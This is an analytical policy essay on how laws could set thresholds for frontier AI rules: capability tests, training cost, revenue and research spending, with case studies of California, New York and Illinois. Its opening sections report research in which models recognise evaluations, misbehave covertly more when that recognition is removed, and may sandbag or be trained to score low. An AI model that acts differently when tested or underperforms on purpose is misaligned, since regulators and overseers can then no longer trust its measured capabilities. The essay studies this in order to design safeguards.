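Some models already recognise tests of their conduct and behave differently because of it. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes joint research by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. The researchers compared an early and a late version of a model from one long training run. The early version showed awareness of being tested in 2% of cases, and the late version in 20.6%. Covert misbehaviour increased when the researchers removed reasoning about a possible test and decreased when they inserted it.

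These experiments measured honesty and obedience, so they do not show a model hiding a skill. Awareness of being tested could even raise a capability score, because the late version regularly searched for the program that would grade it. But the results undermine the assumption that a model behaves the same way in a test as elsewhere. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that this awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

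The 20.6% figure also includes only awareness researchers could see in the model's reasoning. Hobbhahn asks how far anyone can trust the remaining 80% and worries that trying to remove the awareness may only make it less visible.

A regulator without training details is less likely to detect this problem than the other three. A low score looks the same whether the model is weak or is performing below its ability. The regulator might notice that a model does much better in ordinary use than in the official test, but uneven ability could also explain the gap. Training records would help more, since they could show whether the developer had trained the model to do badly.

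### How a legal trigger changes the incentives

At present, developers want high scores. OpenAI cited the 99.9% result when it launched Astra. Two months earlier, it had publicly disputed GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 13.3% and explained how to get a better one. If a score of 30% had triggered legal duties, the company would have had a reason not to dispute the low result. Vanschoren notes that classification as a systemic-risk model has "substantial economic and operational consequences", so the incentive could be strong.

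A developer close to the threshold would still have a reason to correct errors that inflated its score. It could search its own training data for leaked questions, or show that lax tests had accepted incomplete work. Some of these arguments would be right, and they would take the regulator little work to obtain. The regulator could not expect the same help with errors that lowered scores, so it should focus most of its own testing on checking for weak elicitation and sandbagging.

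### Four proposed safeguards

Hobbhahn and colleagues' appeal to reputation assumes customers look at the same results as the regulator. A developer could advertise a strong score from its own harness and submit a weaker one from a standard harness, and both scores would be accurate. Reputation would constrain developers more if the law also counted the best result the developer had published or shown to customers on the same test.

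Fixed procedures are a better remedy for half-hearted testing. The study's instructions give a developer little opportunity to test badly on question-and-answer benchmarks. They give more opportunity in tests of agents, where the study suggests only a command line, a way to run Python and a tool for editing code. A fixed procedure can also make a score from weak elicitation the official result, as ARC Prize's Standard harness would have done for Astra if it had been the only one allowed. Fixed procedures also don't protect against a model that has become worse at the test.

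To address that problem, the study proposes banning developers from training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score. It relies on statistical analysis or whistleblowers to expose violations. Statistical methods have trouble detecting ordinary leaks of test questions into the training data of closed models, so whistleblowers are probably more useful, provided someone inside the company knows about the violation and is willing to report it.

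Hidden test questions would help with both leaks and targeted sandbagging. The regulator could write two sets of equal difficulty, publish one and keep the other secret. If a model scored 85% on the public set and 70% on the hidden one, it had probably seen some of the public questions. If it scored higher on the hidden set, the regulator should ask whether the developer had trained it to fail the public one. This comparison would miss a model that underperformed whenever it recognised that it was being tested, because its scores on both sets would be similarly low.

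Keeping test questions secret also prevents outsiders from finding faults in them. OpenAI was able to audit both SWE-bench sets because they were public. When a regulator tests a closed model through the developer's service, the questions pass through the developer's computers. The regulator would need a contractual or legal ban on the developer keeping them, or fresh questions for each test.

The proposal's last safeguard replaces the developer's result with the regulator's own if the regulator gets substantially better performance "with the same methods" that the developer said it used. This would correct the score of a developer that reported 40% when its stated method produced 60%, but it would not help if the developer had chosen a poor method and described it honestly. In Astra's case, a regulator that repeated the Standard test would have got about 62.7% again. The rule should therefore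 let the regulator use any method available to the model's customers.

Precedence is also of little use without good access. For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning and a guide to OpenAI's own harness. Even with this access, METR could not produce a robust number. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR says that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Whether a regulator can compel similar access depends on its legal powers.

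### What a legal measurement would have to specify

A law could leave most of the technical detail to a regulator's published instructions, but those instructions would have to settle the following points before anyone ran the test:

- They would identify the exact version of the model and require a test without safeguards, since a refusal can look like inability. They would also state how much further training makes a new test necessary.
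- They would name a dated edition of the benchmark, with known faults removed, and require testers to rescore the reference model whenever the questions changed. If questions leaked, the regulator would replace them, because nobody knows how many points to deduct.
- They would list the permitted harnesses, tools, levels of reasoning effort and spending limits. If several set-ups were allowed, the highest score would count, for the reference model as well.
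- They would define cheating. Testers would repair the task and run it again where possible, and the instructions would state how to score any attempts they could not repeat.
- They would fix the number of runs and the treatment of uncertainty. METR's lowest estimate had an interval of 5 to 40 hours, so a threshold of 24 hours could give either answer.
- They would require the developer to keep full records of its official test runs, disclose better results it had obtained elsewhere, and declare that it had not trained the model to raise or lower its score.

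Even with these rules, a test may produce no usable result, as with GPT-5.6 Sol, so the law needs a default for that case. If an unmeasurable model counted as below the threshold, a developer would benefit from a model that cheated too often to measure. It would be safer to cover the model provisionally and lift that coverage once the developer and the regulator had obtained a usable result. Some harmless models would carry extra duties for a few months, but their developers would have a good reason to help fix the test.

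## Training cost as a criterion

A law can avoid the difficulties of capability testing by using training cost as its criterion. Developers budget for a large training run before it starts, so a cost figure is available as early as a compute figure, and nobody has to choose a benchmark or a harness. Legislators passed bills with a $100 million threshold in California in 2024 and in New York in 2025, but neither threshold is law today.

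### The $100 million tests

California's SB 1047 would have covered a model if training it took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. The developer would have assessed the cost using average cloud prices at the start of training. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) notes that the bill also had a secondary threshold for further training of a model it already covered. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. One of his objections was that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

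New York's RAISE Act used the same two numbers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, and its definitions are in print 6953-B of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025):

- Compute cost is "the cost incurred to pay for compute used in the final training run". The developer calculates it from the "average published market prices of cloud compute in the United States" at the start of training, "as reasonably assessed by the person doing the training".
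- A frontier model is a model trained with more than 10^26 operations and with a compute cost above $100 million. (A model distilled from a frontier model also qualified, above $5 million.)
- A large developer, the kind of company to which the duties applied, has trained at least one frontier model and has spent more than $100 million "in compute costs in aggregate" on training frontier models.

The aggregate test was almost redundant, because a company that had trained one ordinary frontier model had, by definition, already spent more than $100 million on it. Only a company whose frontier models were all distilled could meet the first half of the definition but not the second.

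Both states also required a model to exceed the compute threshold and the cost threshold. Except for distilled and further-trained models, the cost test could therefore only exempt models above the compute threshold, not add dangerous models that used fewer than 10^26 operations.

### Why New York removed the test

A New York governor can sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it in the next session, through a chapter amendment. Governor Hochul signed the chapter amendment to this law on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed the whole article and replaced it with one based on California's SB 53. A frontier model is now any foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of training cost, and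 a $500 million revenue test determines which developers count as large.

The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (SB 6953B/AB 6453A)* gives 19 March 2026 as the date the original act would take effect. The dollar tests may therefore have been in force for eight days, but nobody appears to have applied them.

No official document seems to explain why the cost test was removed. None of the amendment's ten opening legislative findings mentions it. The passage of Hochul's approval memo in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* doesn't mention it either. That passage describes the agreed changes as "certain clarifications" and lists new rules on safety frameworks and incident reports. Hochul did give a reason for the law as a whole. In Axios'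 *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), she says it builds on California's framework and creates a "unified benchmark" among the leading technology states.

Press accounts of the negotiations are consistent with that reason. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that Hochul proposed rewriting the entire bill in California's exact words, and that legislators then negotiated some of their own measures back in. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) says she reportedly threatened a veto otherwise. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* attributes the changes partly to pressure from the technology industry. None of these accounts describes an argument specifically about cost. The test most likely disappeared because California's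 text did not contain one, in which case the repeal is poor evidence that cost is a bad criterion.

It did change who has the heavier duties. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* pointed out that the cost test would reach developers that have no revenue but still do very large training runs, as people believe Ilya Sutskever's company Safe Superintelligence is doing. In MultiState's view, both versions cover the most advanced developers. That is true of the companies with the best-selling models, but a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell now has only the lighter duties, and only if its training exceeds 10^26 operations.

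### Compute multiplied by a price

Under the New York and California definitions, a model's cost was its training compute converted into dollars:

Cost = operations ÷ (useful operations per chip per second × 3,600) × hourly price of a chip

If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of 10^26 operations takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $139 million. If the price per operation halves, the same run costs about $69 million and falls below the threshold.

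Jack Clark also estimated that lower figure in 2024 for a run of the same size. He used the same $2 an hour but assumed the chips did twice as much useful work per second. So two developers could carry out runs of identical size in the same month, and the law would cover only the one that used its chips less efficiently. The exempt model might well be the better one, since engineers who use chips more efficiently are probably good at other parts of training too.

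The table keeps the speed at 4 × 10^14 and changes only the price.

| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations that $100 million buys | Smallest run above both thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | $278 million | 3.6 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| $2.00 | $139 million | 7.2 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| $1.00 | $69 million | 1.4 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| $0.50 | $35 million | 2.9 × 10^26 | 2.9 × 10^26 |

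When compute costs more than $1.44 an hour, the dollar test is redundant, because any training run of 10^26 operations costs more than $100 million. Below that price, the dollar test determines which models the law covers, instead of the compute threshold.

The developer's choice of price therefore matters a lot when prices are near that point. The bill's definition of compute cost doesn't specify whether the average includes older chips, long-term contracts or only hourly rental rates, although *RTFB*, a commentary on the bill, called the definition "as clear and generous as one could hope". A developer might reasonably arrive at $1.40 and report a cost of $97 million for the 69-million-hour run, or arrive at $1.50 and report $104 million.

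### A fixed dollar threshold over time

If compute gets cheaper, a fixed dollar threshold exempts larger and larger runs. For illustration, if the price per operation started at the level in the $2 row and halved every two years, the smallest covered run would be 1.4 × 10^26 operations after two years, 2.9 × 10^26 after four and 5.8 × 10^26 after six.

Better algorithms raise the level of capability at which a dollar threshold takes effect, as they do for a compute threshold, and cheaper computing raises it further. A model that cost $99 million in 2031 could be far more capable than one that cost $150 million in 2025, yet only the older model would be covered.

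This drift may appeal to a legislator who wants the law to follow the leading edge. The number of models above 10^26 operations is growing quickly, and a dollar threshold would make the number of regulated models grow more slowly without anyone having to amend the law. But the threshold would track the price of chips, which has no fixed relation to how far ahead the leading developers are. If they all tripled their spending while prices stayed the same, the threshold would not move. A legislator who wants to control a fixed level of danger would see the drift as a loophole that grows every year.

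Casper and colleagues recommend that regulators review thresholds regularly, for example every three or six months. Regulators could lower the dollar figure whenever compute became cheaper, but if they lowered it exactly in step, it would always correspond to the same number of operations, and stating that number in the law would be simpler.

The better argument for a dollar threshold is that a company that spends $100 million on one training run can also afford security staff and a risk assessment. This supports using cost to exempt small developers, roughly as the two bills did. It does not make cost a better measure of danger than compute, and a cost test has the same flaws as a compute test. If the price per unit of compute were the same for both models, a cost threshold set between GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 would very likely have covered only GPT-4.5, the weaker model.

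### What counts as a cost

A model's training cost depends on both the price and which activities count as training, and the choice of activities can easily double the total. The table shows a hypothetical project under the original RAISE Act and under the principles that Casper and colleagues propose.

| Item | Cost | Original RAISE Act | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training of the released model | $70 million | Counts | Counts |
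| Post-training of the same model | $20 million | Probably counts | Counts |
| Failed and abandoned runs | $25 million | Left out | Counts |
| An in-house model built to write training data | $40 million | Left out | Counts |
| Data bought from human experts | $15 million | Left out | Counts |
| Tests for national-security risks | $5 million | Left out | Left out |
| Staff | $80 million | Left out | Left out |
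| Total | $255 million | $90 million | $170 million |

With a threshold of $100 million, the developer is exempt under the first set of rules and covered under the second.

Casper and colleagues argue that a developer should count all the technical costs and compute it spent on a project, including runs whose results it didn't use, since developers often train several versions and keep the best. A narrower rule gives developers a reason to move spending into whatever category the law doesn't count. In 2024, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, had recommended counting only end-to-end training and leaving out discarded branches. Casper and colleagues regard that exclusion as a loophole.

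New York's bill narrowed as it moved through the legislature. In March 2025, the first print of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) counted the compute "used in training a model". The version Hochul signed counted only the compute used in "the final training run".

That phrase is ambiguous for a model trained in stages. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and then 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. At the prices in the first example, the two stages cost $111 million and $56 million. If "final" means the successful attempt rather than earlier trials, the total is $167 million and the law covers the model. If it means the last stage, only the $56 million counts. The first reading is more sensible, but a developer had a good reason to argue for the second, and post-training is now large enough for the difference to matter.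 The amended law avoids the problem by explicitly counting the operations used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

Casper and colleagues make two exceptions to their broad rule. The first is for open resources, such as a free data set or model. The cost of producing these may be unknown, and everyone else can use them too. But a developer could exploit this exception by publishing its own half-trained model and then treating it as a free download. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators might count the cost of anything the developer itself released recently, for instance in the six months before the project began.

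The second exception is for work that only reduces risks to society, such as removing images of child abuse from the training data. Without this exception, a developer close to the threshold could stay exempt by doing less safety work. But much of this work also makes a model more useful. Training a model to follow instructions reliably may make it safer and easier to sell, and a developer would like to classify the whole expense as safety. Casper and colleagues would require an auditable explanation of why each excluded activity adds nothing to the model's capabilities.

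They leave out human labour and hardware purchases. Excluding salaries keeps the total closer to what went into the model, but it can also make the total depend on whether the developer buys data or employs people to produce it. The $15 million of expert data in the table counts because the developer bought it. If the developer had employed the same experts, their pay would arguably be labour, and the total would fall to $155 million.

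A training cost criterion needs a rule for pricing hardware because many large developers own their chips. A company might buy 42,000 chips at $30,000 each, expect them to last four years and use them all for a ten-week run. The chips cost $1.26 billion, and ten weeks is about a twentieth of four years, so the company might assign about $60 million to the run in its accounts, plus electricity and buildings. Renting the same chips at $2 an hour would cost $141 million. New York's and California's definitions sensibly used the cloud price for everyone, which treats owners and renters alike and ignores private discounts.

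### DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese developer DeepSeek published a training cost of about $5.6 million for its DeepSeek-V3 model. The figure became famous because it seemed very low for such a capable model. DeepSeek had multiplied about 2.8 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, much as New York's definition would have required. DeepSeek said in its technical report that the total excluded earlier research and experiments.

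Casper and colleagues use DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 as their example of a count that is too narrow. DeepSeek had improved V3 by distilling abilities from R1, a stronger reasoning model, and the figure did not include R1's training. Casper and colleagues conclude that the real cost was much greater. That is plausible once failed runs and experiments are also included, but they could not quantify the difference because DeepSeek had not published R1's development cost.

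The omission probably would not have mattered for a $100 million threshold. V3's full cost would have to be about 18 times the published figure to cross it, and V3 would still have needed more than 10^26 operations to count as a frontier model in New York. Such an omission matters more for a developer whose narrow count comes to $60 million or $90 million.

### Cost as a second trigger

Casper and colleagues would let either threshold bring a model under the law, whereas the two state bills required both. They reason that a developer can substitute money for compute, or the reverse. For example, a developer could pay human experts for data, which uses no compute, instead of generating it with a model, which uses a lot of compute but little money. To avoid being covered, a developer would have to keep both compute and spending below the thresholds.

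A cost criterion only works if cost includes more than compute. Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and pays specialists $60 million to write its training data. At the earlier prices, the compute costs $69 million, so the model falls below both a compute threshold of 10^26 operations and a $100 million threshold on compute cost. Including the data raises the total to $129 million, which is above the cost threshold. Unlike the number of operations, total cost reflects heavy spending on unusually good data, which can make a model more capable than its compute suggests.

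Even a broad count of training costs would miss a model that learned most of its abilities from another company's model, because its developer would pay only for the queries, which might cost a small fraction of what the other company had spent.

### Checking a cost figure

Cost is better documented than most of the facts in this field. Cloud companies send invoices, data suppliers have contracts, and accountants at large businesses must reconcile the totals. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer that buys answers from another company's model may not know how much compute they took, but knows exactly what it paid. They would require an itemised report that an auditor could check, with a justification for each estimate and exclusion.

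These records are private, and what companies do publish is rarely detailed enough. A listed company's accounts may show what it spent on data centres in a year, but not how much of that went into one model. Outsiders who estimate a model's training cost usually have to estimate its compute first, so any error in the compute estimate carries over to the cost. An error by a factor of 2.2, the average for Epoch AI's compute estimates from benchmark scores, could turn a true cost of $100 million into an estimate of $45 million or $220 million. Uncertainty about prices could add further error.

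Even an auditor with full access would have to contend with the developer's discretion over how to allocate costs among models. If one pre-training run costing $120 million produces three commercial models, the developer could assign the full amount to each, $40 million to each, or nearly all of it to the one the law already covers, and the invoices would be genuine in every case. A law could settle this by assigning the full cost of a shared run to every model that came from it. The cost of shared research is harder to assign, because one experiment may improve every model the company trains for the next two years.

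The first print of New York's bill would have required large developers to report their total compute cost to the attorney general every year. Legislators removed this provision, the only one that would have routinely given the state a cost figure. The maximum fine would have been 5% of that total for a first violation and 15% for later ones, which gave developers a reason to keep the number low. The requirement also applied only to companies that already counted as large developers, so a company that put its own cost at $95 million would not have had to report it.

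To check that $95 million under New York's definition, the attorney general would have needed the number of chip-hours, the type of chip and a fair average price. Invoices would have helped only indirectly, because the law used published prices rather than what the developer had paid. With the chip-hours and a reasonable estimate of how efficiently the chips ran, the attorney general could also have calculated the number of operations.

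## Developer revenue and spending as criteria

An entity-based rule applies based on a feature of the company, such as revenue or research spending, rather than of a single model. New York's law replaced training cost with revenue as a criterion. Because revenue is a total for the whole company, nobody has to divide shared expenses among models, but it also doesn't show what any particular model can do.

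### The $500 million test

California's SB 53 puts its heavier duties on "large frontier developers", meaning, according to the unofficial copy of the act in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Gross revenue is income before expenses, so a company can qualify while losing money. The act does not limit the figure to revenue from AI or to sales in California.

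An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it, directly or through intermediaries. A laboratory with $20 million in sales is therefore a large developer if it belongs to a company that earns $50 billion from advertising. The revenue of an outside investor with a small stake would not count. But the act does not define control, so it is unclear whether the revenue of an investor with 40% of the shares and a veto over major decisions would count.

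Because the test uses figures from the preceding calendar year, a developer moves between tiers only on 1 January. A developer that earned $450 million in 2025 and $2 billion in 2026 has the lighter duties through 31 December 2026 and the heavier ones from 1 January 2027.

The amended New York act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so revenue in 2026 will determine which developers count as large at that point. Illinois's SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, takes effect the same day, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that large developers' framework and audit duties begin a year later, so 2027 is the first revenue year that matters for those duties. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* gives the same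 $500 million figure and the same measuring period, the preceding calendar year. A May amendment to the bill, published by the Illinois General Assembly (2026), defines an affiliate in exactly the same words as California does.

In California, the two tiers have these duties:

| Duty or penalty under SB 53 | Frontier developer with $500 million or less | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model on release | Yes | Yes |
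| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Give staff an anonymous channel for concerns | No | Yes |
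| Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

The basic facts include the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses, but nothing about danger. The last row shows another weakness of the lighter tier. A smaller developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law, but the act's civil penalties apply only to large developers. Employees of a smaller developer can still sue it over retaliation.

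The other two states add requirements for developers above the same revenue threshold. Illinois requires large developers to undergo annual independent audits. In New York, large developers also pay assessments that fund the state's oversight, MultiState reports, so the revenue threshold helps determine which companies fund the regulator.

### Revenue on top of compute

All three laws use revenue in addition to compute. A developer's revenue matters only if the developer has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started training one that it intends to take past that figure. Revenue then determines only whether the heavier duties apply.

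SB 53's revenue test can reduce a developer's duties, but it cannot bring in a developer that the compute threshold misses. A company with $200 billion in revenue has no duties under the law if none of its models used more than 10^26 operations, however dangerous those models are. A startup with no revenue has the lighter duties once it starts a training run large enough to exceed that threshold.

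Adding a revenue criterion to a compute threshold also does not solve the problem of secret compute figures. SB 53 does not require developers to disclose their compute to the public or the state. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in revenue releases a very capable model, and California's attorney general estimates from its benchmark scores that training took 1.4 × 10^26 operations. The developer answers that the true figure was 8 × 10^25, which is below the law's threshold of 10^26. The two numbers differ by a factor of 1.75, less than the average error of 2.2 that Epoch AI found in estimates of this kind, so the attorney general's estimate cannot refute the developer's answer. The developer's revenue is undisputed, but it does not help establish which figure is right.

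A company cannot use this argument for long if it has trained one model clearly above the threshold, because it is then a frontier developer however much compute its other models used. But most of the duties concern only its frontier models. The safety framework, for example, "applies to the large frontier developer's frontier models", so a company could leave out a smaller model that was just as good at finding weaknesses in software. The whistleblower rules are broader because they define catastrophic risk by reference to any foundation model, so a safety employee at a frontier developer can report a danger from a model trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations.

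### From $100 million to $500 million

As of early July 2025, SB 53 had no revenue test and covered anyone who had trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. A working group that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 had advised that compute thresholds work best as a first filter. In response, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed limiting the bill to developers that also had more than $100 million in annual revenue, to avoid overburdening startups.

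The committee took the $100 million figure from Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, published the same month. That proposal gave two alternative thresholds, about $100 million in revenue or about $1 billion a year in research and development (R&D) or capital spending. California adopted only the revenue threshold, although the spending threshold could have covered a laboratory that spent heavily but sold nothing.

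By September the figure was $500 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists the increase among several changes made "to address opposition concerns", along with dropping the audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. It gives no reason for choosing that amount in particular, so the figure looks like the result of bargaining.

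The same amendments created the lighter tier, which partly offsets the increase. A developer that passed the compute threshold but earned $60 million would have had no duties under the July proposal and has a few under the final act. One that earned $300 million would have had all the duties under the July proposal but now has only the light ones.

The main trade associations objected to using developer size as a criterion, so raising the revenue threshold could not have satisfied that objection. In a joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued that the bill should be based on a model's risk instead of its developer's size. They cited DeepSeek as a small company with a powerful model, and quoted the governor's working group, which had also warned against thresholds based on general features of companies. DeepSeek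 is an awkward example for them, though, because the compute threshold would have exempted its V3 model whatever the company's revenue. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours for V3, which at 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip comes to about 4 × 10^24 operations, or one twenty-fifth of the threshold.

New York then adopted California's test. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, the change narrowed the group of developers with additional duties. In her memorandum on the original bill, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Hochul complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Her complaint supports setting a clear numerical threshold but does not justify the specific number New York adopted.

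### The argument for regulating companies

The three state laws use revenue mainly to spare small companies. A more ambitious argument would make the company the main object of regulation. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later joined the White House science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, set it out for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The argument of Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, has roughly these premises:

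1. The main task of frontier regulation for now is to help governments and the public understand new risks while experts still disagree about them.
2. Training compute is a deteriorating guide to those risks. OpenAI's small o1-mini model outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and almost certainly fell below 10^26 operations.
3. A trigger based directly on dangerous capabilities would be premature, because nobody agrees on how to measure them. It would also discourage developers from looking for them.
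4. Regulating uses of AI comes too late for risks that arise in training, such as a model that learns to deceive. It also burdens a huge number of ordinary businesses.
5. Some serious risks do not belong to any one model. A spy might steal an unpublished training method, or an employee might sabotage a company's safety systems.
6. Few companies work at the frontier, perhaps five to ten in the United States, and that group changes more slowly than the models do.

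They conclude that a law should generally apply to a developer because of what the company is or does, and should then address all of its risky activities together. They compare this with financial regulation, where regulators supervise the bank itself because its products can become dangerous overnight if its internal processes fail. Drugs, by contrast, can be approved one at a time because a drug stays much the same after it leaves the factory.

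The premise about measuring danger is persuasive. A company already covered by the law because of its size gains nothing by scoring low on the test or skipping it. The premise about risks outside any single model is also persuasive, and examples of such risks go beyond security. A company might own a highly capable agent that knows little biology and a much weaker model trained on dangerous biological data. Neither may be very dangerous alone, but the agent could consult the weaker model.

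The claim that the group of companies is stable is less certain, because DeepSeek went from obscurity to worldwide attention within months. Legislators can follow a company's spending more easily than changes in training methods, but that helps only if the next important developer already spends heavily.

For the trigger itself, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose spending, not revenue. Their sample text covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion on covered AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Covered research means work on training models with broad data, where the express or foreseeable aim is a range of abilities comparable to ordinary human thought. They also mention several variants:

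- spending on compute alone;
- either a compute-spending figure or a total research figure;
- both figures together;
- a hybrid in which a single model above 10^26 operations, or above $100 million in training compute, brings all of the developer's risky activities under the law.

They call the hybrid a possible intermediate step. The state laws have a similar trigger, but their duties are much less similar, and most concern only frontier models.

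An entity-based law would also not have to define a new model. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a report when it releases a new or "substantially modified" frontier model, and can argue about whether an update qualifies. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the company report at regular intervals on major new capabilities in any of its systems, whether or not it calls them new, with extra reports before especially risky decisions.

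### Laboratories without sales and rich companies with ordinary models

SB 53's revenue test is meant to identify "well-resourced" developers. When the state's Department of Technology reviews the definitions each year, it must try to ensure that the term "large frontier developer" applies to them. But revenue is a poor measure of resources for a young laboratory, which may run on investors' money for years before it sells anything.

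Ilya Sutskever's company Safe Superintelligence has reportedly raised about $3 billion, enough for several training runs of 10^26 operations. It said at its founding that its first product would be a safe superintelligence, and it appears to have little or no revenue. If it carried out such a run, it would have only the lighter duties.

Those duties require very little of a company that releases nothing, even though a company that keeps a very powerful model to itself is among the developers a state would most want to hear from. A company has to publish the basic facts about a frontier model only when it deploys the model, which means making it available to outsiders for purposes other than development and testing. The duty to send the state summaries of risks from internal use was designed for unreleased models, but it applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Below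 that threshold, a company that releases nothing must still report incidents, avoid misleading statements and protect whistleblowers, but it faces no civil penalty for breaking the first two rules.

Replacing revenue with research spending answers much of this objection, since a laboratory has to pay for a model before it can sell it, but the threshold would have to be low enough. A company with $3 billion could spend $750 million a year for four years without reaching Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion annual threshold, and train models above 10^26 operations in each of those years.

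The opposite error is to burden a rich company whose model is ordinary. The governor's working group feared that size thresholds would catch large firms in other industries that were only experimenting with AI. In the state laws, the compute requirement prevents most of this, because a supermarket chain that builds a modest chatbot will not use 10^26 operations. A chain that did train a mediocre model on that scale would have the heavier duties, while a startup with a better model of the same size would not. That is unfair to the chain, but an $80 billion company can afford to write a safety framework. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test would exempt the chain unless it spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI.

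Both kinds of test work least well when a small developer produces a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this problem underinclusion. They argue that even if dangerous abilities spread to many developers, the companies at the frontier will still create risks that need their own rules. They admit that they "do not have any very good answer" for developers behind the frontier, but suggest a separate entity-based law if only a few such companies exist, and otherwise large investments in society's defences. California's legislators similarly acknowledged in the findings of SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and require further legislation.

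This is a fair defence of entity-based rules as one part of a system. It does not support relying on them alone.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider whether a developer could evade the threshold by dividing its research among several companies that each spent less than that amount. They reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with such schemes, for example by treating companies under common control as one, and that the evasion would be obvious with so few developers at the frontier. California's affiliate rule treats such companies as one when counting revenue. Grouping companies this way works less well if the developer really gives up control, for instance by moving a research team into a new company and keeping only 30% of the shares.

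A more recent proposal, Anthropic (2026), would cover developers whose models take more than 10^25 operations to train and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It restores the spending alternative that California left out and lowers the compute threshold tenfold. Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, because a broader test would extend the duties it already has to rivals with smaller sales, but that is no reason to reject a proposal that closes a gap.

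The table applies the three approaches to four invented developers.

| Developer | State laws | Anthropic's 2026 proposal | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with no sales, $1.2 billion in AI research, 2 × 10^26 operations | Light duties | Covered | Covered |
| Retailer with $80 billion in sales but little from AI, $200 million in AI research, 1.2 × 10^26 operations | Heavy duties | Not covered | Not covered |
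| AI company with $600 million in sales, $700 million in AI research, 6 × 10^25 operations | No duties | Covered | Not covered |
| Startup with $40 million in sales, $150 million in AI research, 8 × 10^24 operations and a model that excels at virology | No duties | Not covered | Not covered |

All three approaches miss the startup, whose model may be the most dangerous of the four. Only a test of the model itself, or a regulator's decision about it, would bring the startup under regulation.

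### Anthropic in 2024

Claude 3 Opus set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index when Anthropic released it in early 2024. If SB 53 had been in force, Anthropic's tier would have depended on its 2023 revenue. No audited figure appears to be public, but Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, has said in interviews that revenue grew from zero to about $100 million that year. If he meant the annualized rate reached by December, the total for the year was lower.

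Even if his number is off by a factor of four, Anthropic would not have been a large frontier developer. The company with the highest-scoring model in the world would have had at most the lighter duties, and probably none. Epoch did not place any model above 10^26 operations until Grok-3 a year later, so Claude 3 Opus would presumably have failed the compute test, whatever Anthropic's revenue.

Amodei has described Anthropic's revenue as growing from about $100 million to $1 billion in 2024. If those were annual rates at the beginning and end of the year, and growth was steady, revenue for 2024 totalled about $390 million. That total would have kept Anthropic below the $500 million line throughout 2025, the year it released Claude Opus 4. On the same assumptions, its annual rate passed $500 million in September 2024, more than fifteen months before the heavier duties could have begun on 1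 January 2026.

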